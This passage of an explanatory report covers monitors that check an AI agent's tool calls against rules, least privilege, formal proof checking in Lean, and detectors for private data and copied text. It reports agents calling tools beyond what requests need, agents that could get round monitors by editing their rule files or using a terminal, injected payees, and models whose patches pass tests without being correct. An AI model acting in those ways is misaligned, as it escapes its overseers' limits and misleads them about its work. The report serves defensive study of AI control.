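3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", trusted software turns the request into a call to the payment system. The model never contacts that system itself.

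Each field has a type, such as a number or an account, so a rule can compare the amount with a limit without interpreting any prose. The rules can also use the agent's identity, earlier actions and a record of where each value came from. NOMOS, a monitor built by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the refund agent writes that it has checked for earlier refunds, a monitor like this ignores the statement.

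Bhattarai and Vu prove that no model output can make a denied action run if the monitor sees every action, the agent cannot alter the monitor, and the monitor is ordinary code that applies its rules correctly. The first two conditions are Schneider's. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical value depends on whether a real system meets the conditions. An agent with a refund tool and an unrestricted terminal may also be able to pay through the terminal. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its rules. The rules can also contain mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but mistakenly exempted one such command.

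Monitors can fail to run, and developers handle this differently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a monitor that allows a request if the code for a rule crashes, so that a bug doesn't block good requests. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one that blocks the request. Blocking is the safer choice for payments.

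### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. This is fairly easy for a phone app, because the app does a fixed job and its developer can list the permissions in advance. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a general-purpose agent's job changes with each request, so the permissions it needs change too.

Agents don't limit themselves to what a request needs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and health care. For each request, annotators had worked out the smallest set of tools that would answer it. "Check my balance", for example, needs only the tool that returns the balance, but an agent may also fetch the customer's transactions and card details. The measure is

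scope ratio = tools called ÷ tools needed

All seven models called more tools than they needed, with average ratios of tools called to tools needed ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. They made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. The models kept almost exactly to the necessary tools when the request was precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio is less impressive because it also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model.

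The standard is strict because it counts anything the user's words don't require, even extra information that some users would welcome. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people judge 340 of the extra calls. The judges considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted.

When the prompt listed exactly the tools a request needed, the ratio fell to 0.96 and the models still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the list included a few extra tools, the models used more of those too, roughly in proportion to how many there were. A monitor could enforce such a list, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using a listed tool unnecessarily. An exact list also requires somebody to know in advance which tools the task needs.

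Asking the models to justify each planned call made the problem slightly worse, raising the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42 on the less precise requests. The ratio fell to 1.68 when the models also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify, but they then called 89% of the necessary tools instead of 94%.

A company can still set an upper limit on an agent's permissions without knowing each task. Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, use two sets of rules. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions, and the agent's developer can narrow them but not widen them. Their monitor also removes protected fields from a tool's response before the agent sees it. They tested it on simulated versions of two business systems. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

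The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. The share they completed safely rose by about 22 percentage points, which means that much of what they no longer fulfilled had involved data or actions that were off limits. In four answers, an agent still inferred a protected value it had never received.

### Rules with memory

A limit on each payment doesn't prevent an agent from making the same payment twice. To prevent that, the company needs a rule such as "one refund per booking", and the monitor has to keep its own list of refunded bookings. If the booking in a request is already on the list, the monitor denies the request. Otherwise, it adds the booking and allows the request. This prevents a second refund even if the agent fails to search for earlier ones, as long as the list includes refunds made by staff.

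If the monitor waits for the payment system's confirmation before recording a refund, the agent can pay twice. This happens when the payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. Agenra, a monitor described by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), avoids this by counting each permitted attempt before the tool runs, and it doesn't restore the allowance if the tool fails. The drawback is that a refund that did fail needs a new authorization.

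In NOMOS, a customer's "yes" covers one attempted change. In one test, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool rejected it because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the monitor blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a person. This is inconvenient, but the monitor cannot check whether the second request matches what the customer agreed to.

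### Labels that record where data came from

Some rules depend on the source of a value as well as the value itself. The monitor can attach a label to each piece of data, recording how sensitive it is and whether it came from a trusted source. When a tool combines two pieces of data, Agenra calculates the new label like this:

- sensitivity of the result = the higher of the two sensitivities
- result is trusted = both inputs are trusted

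A confidential report stays confidential when somebody adds a public paragraph to it. Only a tool the developer has approved for the purpose, such as one that removes private fields, can lower a report's sensitivity. The label "trusted" means only that the developer chose to rely on the source, so the data may still be wrong.

Labels are hard to maintain once data has passed through a language model, because a sentence the model writes could draw on any of its inputs. Agenra deals with this by storing each tool result under a name. The agent refers to a value by its name instead of retyping it, so the monitor can trace the value to the tool that produced it.

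Rules about origin can also block a lot of legitimate work. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks, to test rules that mostly let an agent act only on targets the user had named. The banking rules also allowed payees already in the transaction history. In banking, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, which could be chance in such a small test. In Slack, a workplace messaging service, it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A Slack user might ask for a summary of an article a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link the user never typed. The rule can't distinguish that link from one an outsider planted.

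### Running the refund company's rules

The travel company could give its monitor four rules for refunds:

1. Only the refund agent may request one.
2. The amount may not exceed £500.
3. Each booking may have one refund.
4. The money must go to the card that paid for the booking.

The agent first asks to send £300.90 to the account number in the customer's message. After the monitor denies this, the agent asks to send the same amount to the original card.

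| Rule | £300.90 to the account in the message | £300.90 to the original card |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by the refund agent | Allow | Allow |
| No more than £500 | Allow | Allow |
| First refund for this booking | Allow | Allow |
| Payee is the original card | Deny | Allow |
| **Result** | **Denied** | **Paid** |

With only the first three rules, the money would have gone to an unverified account. The fourth rule stops that payment. The monitor counts only the attempts it allows, so the denied request doesn't use up the booking's one refund.

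The second payment obeys all four rules, but it is £100.30 more than the £200.60 that the agent's own formula gives for the two nights booked. The monitor's result shows that the agent had permission to make the payment, but none of the rules cover whether the customer was owed that amount.

The company could add a rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid. Two nights at £118 cost £236, so the monitor would deny a refund of £300.90, but it would still allow an overpayment of up to £35.40. To catch these smaller overpayments, the monitor would have to recompute the refund, and it would need another rule to check whether the customer is entitled to one.

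Bhattarai and Vu similarly distinguish authorization from overall safety. A monitor can stop an agent from sending email without permission, but an agent with permission can still send a harmful email.

### Rules written by hand

The simplest way to get rules is to have a programmer write them from the company's policy. Reddy and colleagues did this for the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

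With four added rules that check each request against the database before the tool runs, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many trials. The share of tasks that the model completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rule on cancellations. Reddy and colleagues compared the requests each rule blocked with the correct solutions to the tasks:

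| Rule | Requests blocked | Rightly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| The number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage rule was usually wrong. A company should measure the precision of each rule separately, because a good overall result can hide a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their rules on the same 50 tasks, so the rules may do less well on new tasks.

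An agent that is blocked from taking a bad action doesn't always choose a good one instead. In one task, the agent kept trying actions that the same rule blocked, and it failed all five attempts. The rules also didn't help in a retail test, where the tools already refused forbidden requests.

### Rules compiled from a policy document

NOMOS automates much of the programmer's work. Software splits the policy into clauses, and a language model turns them into candidate rules five times, using a fixed list of conditions that people prepared. Ordinary code then repairs or discards rules that could never work, and keeps those that appear in enough of the five runs. After that, the monitor needs no language model and takes a few millionths of a second per decision.

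The repair step was essential. One retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. In a test without the repair step's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but NOMOS produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

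They then measured how many of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy, using a separate set of rules that they had written by hand:

| Test | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

Many of the original violations were changes that the customer hadn't separately confirmed. If one "yes" counts as confirming several changes announced together, the violation rates without the monitor fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the monitor still reduces both. With the monitor, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks.

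Over half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go. The monitor let through refunds that broke it, as the travel company's monitor would have done without its fourth rule.

The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the 16 written by hand, with the agent completing 47.6% of tasks against 42.8%. The same compiled rules also worked with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, reducing the share of its changes that broke the policy from 86.9% without the monitor to 7.1%.

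### Rules generated for each task

A fixed set of rules suits an agent that handles refunds all day. It suits a personal assistant less well, because one request may require sending money while the next has nothing to do with it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes new rules for each request before the agent starts work. That model normally sees only the request and the documentation for the tools, so nothing the agent reads later can influence the rules. The exception is when the user delegates part of the task to a document, such as a to-do list.

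Suppose a user writes, "refund the person who sent me money last week". Sapien can require the agent to list the user's transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount in last week's records. A simple list of permitted tools would allow a payment of any amount to anyone.

To test the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the attacker could still achieve their goal within the rules. On AgentDojo, the rules ruled out 93–95% of the attacks, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien's rules ruled out 64.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the list ruled out 32.4%. The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without rules. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the rules takes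 time.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as what an email said. Sapien can use a model judge to check such things, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool every judge, so these results are a worst case. In another 16% of the remaining cases on Toolathlon, the model could have written a stricter rule. It also made some rules too strict, such as one that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

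Users' requests often leave out information needed to write a permission rule. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, another system in which a model writes rules for each task, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases with Progent and in none with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't specify the payee. NOMOS took its rule about payees from a written policy, so the rule didn't depend on how the request was worded. Yu and colleagues wrote that policy because AgentDojo doesn't include one.

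### A verified monitor can still lack a rule

Agenra goes further than the other systems in checking the monitor itself. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Shivakumar and colleagues proved, among other things, that the core stays within its usage limits and correctly checks which tool produced a value. The proofs don't cover the Python code that passes requests to the core, or whether the tools match their descriptions.

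In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The rules require the content to be public, the address to come from a particular directory and the number of attempts to be at most one. These rules would also let the agent send Alice unrelated public text, so another rule must require the content to come from the tool that extracts the report's public parts. Even then, the agent could run the tool on a different document. They observe that if a requirement is missing from the policy, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule".

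Adding or widening rules can also have surprising effects. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If the developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can then delete A again but not B.

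Agenra can check whether a change to the rules preserves every sequence of actions that the old rules allowed. In a test of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that did and none of the other 30. Passing this check doesn't show that a change is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves everything the agent could do before, but also lets it send the report twice.

### Is the monitor or the rulebook the harder problem?

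Bhattarai and Vu argue that fixed boundaries outside the model are essential. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text in a single stream, and the markers that separate them are text that an outsider can imitate. Training can make a model less likely to follow the wrong instructions, but can't guarantee that it never will.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agrees that developers should treat the model as untrusted. But it warns that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people want, and it calls checking whether it does an open research problem. On this view, the difficult part is turning a request in ordinary language into the right rules.

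The airline agent in the NOMOS test had the whole policy in its prompt but still broke it in about two thirds of its changes, so telling a model the rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them. Once a monitor was in place, most of the remaining problems came from rules that were missing, too loose or too strict. A company with a working monitor is therefore likely to prevent more mistakes by improving the rules than by improving the monitor.

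Users can help by clarifying vague requests before the agent acts. If a user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien currently allows a reply to either, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user which one. But with frequent questions, users may approve requests they don't understand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes using formal verification to prove that generated rules enforce the intended limits, but such a proof also needs a precise statement of those limits.

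## Checking programs and proofs against a specification

Models also write code, from short scripts to repairs in large software projects. Developers can check a program in several ways against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Stronger checks take more work.

### From compiling to proof

Suppose again that the travel company charges its 15% cancellation fee on the first night only. The company asks a model for a function that calculates refunds, and the model writes this in Python:

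```python
def refund(nights: int, rate: float) -> float:
    return round(nights * rate * 0.85, 2)
```

This takes 15% off every night. The company runs two tests:

```python
assert refund(1, 118) == 100.30
assert refund(1, 80) == 68.00
```

Both pass because the two ways of charging the fee give the same result for one night. For two nights at £118 each, the function returns £200.60, but the customer is owed £218.30.

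| Check | How it works | What a pass establishes | The refund function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Software translates the program into a form the computer can run | The program follows the language's rules | Passes |
| Static analysis | A tool searches the program for known kinds of mistake without running it | The tool found no mistakes of those kinds | Passes |
| Tests | Software runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | The program gives the expected results on those inputs | Passes |
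| Formal proof | A proof checker verifies an argument that covers every input | The program meets the specification as written | Fails, because no such proof exists |

A compiler is designed to preserve what the program does, so if the program charges the wrong fee, the compiled version will too. Static analysis can find text where the function needs a number, but it doesn't have the company's terms to check the fee against. Because of Rice's theorem, these tools also miss some faults or raise false alarms.

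The security company Trail of Bits gives an example of a weak check in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* The company's plagiarism detector crashed on a user's computer, and Claude rewrote a function to fix it. The crash disappeared, but the detector now returned nothing. The original function had been fine, and the crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's computer couldn't tell apart. Anyone who checked only for a crash would have accepted the repair, but the project's tests failed.

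### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, but not the tests. Its code change is correct by the benchmark's standard if it makes the failing tests for that problem pass and doesn't break any tests that passed before.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches, most of which had passed, written by five models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they didn't know which patches came from models. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, scored 50%.

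Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is mostly a matter of judgment. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models had a chance to revise a patch after feedback, as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

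Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- **Too narrow (35.5%).** The tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
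- **Too wide (18.8%).** The tests check for things that the description leaves out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated only 5–10%.

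OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public problems are broken too. For 9.4% of the problems, the fault engineers chose most often was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In a review by AI agents and a researcher, this figure was 4.1%.

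### How Lean checks a proof

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, but a proof can cover all of them. Lean, the language that Agenra's developers used for their monitor, works like this:

1. **State the theorem.** For the refund function, it could say that for any rate and any number of nights from one up, the refund equals nights × rate − 0.15 × rate, rounded to the penny.
2. **Write a proof.** A person or a model writes the argument, often using commands that make Lean fill in routine steps.
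3. **Expand the proof.** Lean converts the argument into a proof object that spells out every step.
4. **Check each step.** A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

Users have to trust only the kernel. If a model writes a bad proof, or a bug in the software that expands the proof introduces an error, a correct kernel will reject the result. Users should also check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and doesn't contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

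Rice's theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because the kernel only has to check a proof that someone supplies. If nobody finds a proof, the question stays unresolved. Models are now good at finding proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

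The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel skipped a check. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting a different bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

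People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where a second checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. But de Moura reports that when OpenAI helped search for more bugs in the kernel, the second checker nanoda caught all the bugs they found. This is a good reason to use a second checker, as long as it is up to date.

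Lean now comes with several checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that compiler bugs could still affect con-leche, so its developers also made a version in another programming language. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

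Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) got Lean to show check marks beside a nonsense proof by exploiting a fault in how it splits up text. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement even though it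 can't be proved.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Suppose a developer stores prices and fees as natural numbers of pence and proves that the price minus the fee is never negative. The proof is valid, but it doesn't rule out a fee larger than the price.

The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show why readers need to check which theorem the Lean code states. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers without Lean code because of a sign error. But Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary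 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

Checking a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

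Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the argument in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, but the correct factors are (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem with the correct factors, but the written proof was still wrong.

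Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In one step, the written proof bounds a result using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper should check whether the Lean code proves that exact step.

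### Bugs in verified software

Programs have a further problem, because they depend on other software, networks and disks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. The developers of each had proved its central parts correct. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

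| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A server expected each network read to return a whole request and crashed when it got only part of one |
| Specification | 2 | One system's specification didn't require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that every program had passed |

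The server with the incomplete specification handled repeated requests correctly. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn that feature off, the program still passed verification. In a payment system, the changed program could pay the same refund twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it part of what they had set out to prove.

The build tool treated an unresolved check as a pass. It stopped reading after the message that the verifier had finished with no errors, so it missed the next message, about the prover crashing. It even passed programs containing the claim that "false" was true.

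Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs made the software more reliable. The study shows where to look for bugs, but its three research prototypes are too few to establish how often verified products fail.

Developers can find gaps in a specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still meets the specification. The same method works for tests. If they change the refund function to charge the fee only once, its results for longer stays change but both tests still pass, so the tests don't check whether the fee is charged more than once.

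Translating a program before proving it correct can introduce mistakes. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents translate a program and its specification into a language made for verification, then look for a proof. The paper warns that the proof applies only to the translated program, because not all of the translation has been formally verified.

Small differences between languages can mean that a proof about translated code doesn't hold for the original. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python, and all three wrote n + 1. Python can always produce the larger number, but C has a largest integer, and adding 1 to it may crash the program or give a nonsense result. A proof that the Python function always returns a number larger than its input would be valid, but it wouldn't hold for the C function.

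### Translating text into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a model's answers against a company's written rules, apply the same idea to ordinary text. AWS uses the example of an employee who asks about parental leave:

1. **Turn the policy into rules.** The service extracts if-then rules and named variables from the company's policy document. One rule says that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so that a person can review it.
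2. **Translate the conversation.** Several language models separately convert the question and answer into values. The employee works full time and has been there for 18 months, so the models record `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`. The answer says that the employee is eligible, which becomes the claim to check.
3. **Compare the translations.** The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If too few agree, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.
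4. **Check the logic.** A conventional program called an SMT solver tests whether the claim must be true given the rules and the facts. Here it must be, so the result is VALID.

The solver is reliable, so if the rules are right and the result is wrong, the mistake is most likely in the translation. AWS says the variable descriptions matter most. For example, if the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't include an instruction to convert years into months, the models may not turn "2 years" into 24. Agreement between models helps less than it seems, since models often make the same mistakes, as they did in the nine-judge panel.

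AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) reports that the service identifies correct answers with up to 99% accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says this figure applies to unambiguous translations. A company would need to measure how many of its own answers translate unambiguously and how many wrong answers pass.

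The solver also relies on the facts as stated in the conversation. Suppose the travel company's policy says that customers who cancel a package get a refund within 14 days. If a customer writes "I canceled my package" and the agent replies that a refund is due within 14 days, the check can return VALID even though the company's records show that the customer booked only a hotel.

Research on translating text into logic has reported high accuracy, but mostly on clear text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for describing the order of events. Its translations were correct 96.4% of the time on one strictly filtered set of examples and 100% on another. To build its test sets, the study removed 48.43% of the original data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system performed poorly on driving laws, mainly because the wording of the laws didn't match the basic terms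 available for the formulas.

When there is no correct translation to compare with, developers can translate the logic back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One accepts a translation if the two texts are similar enough, and another uses a model judge to compare them clause by clause. The similarity check has the same weakness as approximate matching of quotations. If "15% of the first night" comes back as "15% of each night", the wording is almost the same, but the customer gets the wrong refund.

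## Checking for private data, copied text and harmful content

Companies often tell developers that a model must never reveal private data, copy protected text or write anything harmful. Code can enforce part of each rule exactly, but the rest depends on what the text means, who reads it and what they do with it.

### Card numbers and check digits

The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits so that software can catch typing mistakes. A program tests a number in three steps, known as the Luhn algorithm:

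1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Here is the calculation for a short made-up number, 527184:

| Digit | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 10 | | 14 | | 16 | |
| Counts as | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The total is 20, so the number passes. If someone types 521184 instead, the third digit counts as 2, the total is 17 and the number fails. The test catches any single wrong digit, but one in ten random numbers also passes.

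A number can have the right form and a correct check digit without being a card number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111". The paper's detector is a small trained model that also uses the surrounding words. It flags a number presented as a card number even if the check digit is wrong, because a company may still want to review it.

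A detector's score depends on what the test counts as private data. One public test set labels "YV9022888" in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. Hsu and Berlin relabeled the set, requiring more evidence from the context. With the same outputs, their detector found 90.9% of the driver's license numbers under the new labels but only 30.6% under the old ones.

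The travel company has a simpler option for data it already holds. A program can search each message for card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses that belong to a different customer in the company's records.

### Details that identify a person in combination

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that zip code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans, though none of the three does so alone. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR cover such indirect identification too, so removing names and phone numbers may not make a text anonymous.

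To test anonymization tools, Krčo and colleagues based 100 invented people on US census records and had a model write texts about them, such as transcripts of medical appointments. After each tool had tried to remove the identifying details, the same model tried to identify the person. It succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough details to narrow the search to fewer than five people.

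| How the text gives the details | Identified without a tool | Identified after anonymization (average) |
|---|---|---|
| In standard form | 100% | 44% |
| In an unusual form | 98% | 69% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% |

The tools made little difference when the text only implied the details. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details were highly identifying, so the rates would be lower for most people. They also explain that the share of details removed is a poor measure of privacy, because a tool that removes a person's sex but leaves the date of birth removes half the details but very little of the risk.

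Combined details can also reveal a private fact about someone whose name is known. In an example from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrates in each meal. The guest never mentions diabetes, but the three requests together suggest it. The guest may be happy for a clinic to know this but not for the host to know, so whether the message reveals too much depends on who receives it.

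The benchmark has 5,000 such messages, each with a list of what the sender wants to hide. Presidio, a widely used tool that combines patterns with trained models, found 0.9% of the revealing details. Seven privacy detectors all scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. People scored 23.0 without help, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4. A much smaller model reached 81.8 after training on similar messages. However, an AI model wrote all the messages around planted clues, so real messages may be harder.

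A check that reads one message at a time also misses what the same person revealed earlier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, and that the chance of success rises with each small detail a person posts.

### Matching text against an index

Copying is easier to check, at least when it is exact. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, describe a system that works like this:

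1. **Build an index.** A program stores every run of 25 characters in the protected texts, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation.
2. **Look up the output.** It checks every run of 25 characters in the output against the index.
3. **Join the matches.** If 30 runs in a row match, each starting one character after the last, they form a quotation of 25 + 30 − 1 = 54 characters.
4. **Apply a limit.** The output fails if its longest quotation exceeds a set length, such as 50 or 100 characters.

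The index is a Bloom filter, which stores compact fingerprints instead of the text. It always detects a sequence that was stored, but it occasionally reports a match for one that wasn't. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues indexed 800 gigabytes of text in 1.6 gigabytes by storing only sequences that occurred more than once. If the sequences are too short, the filter blocks common phrases, and if they are too long, it misses real copying.

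GitHub runs a check like this on code from its assistant, Copilot. It compares about 150 characters of each suggestion and the surrounding code with an index of the site's public projects, and typically finds a match for fewer than 1% of suggestions. A suggestion with no match could still be a copy, because the index leaves out private projects and code on other sites, and GitHub updates it only every few months.

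A match doesn't show that the copying was wrong, either. The refund agent can properly quote the law to a customer, but a filter with a 50-character limit would reject its 70-character quotation from regulation 14 if the index included the regulations.

### Close copies

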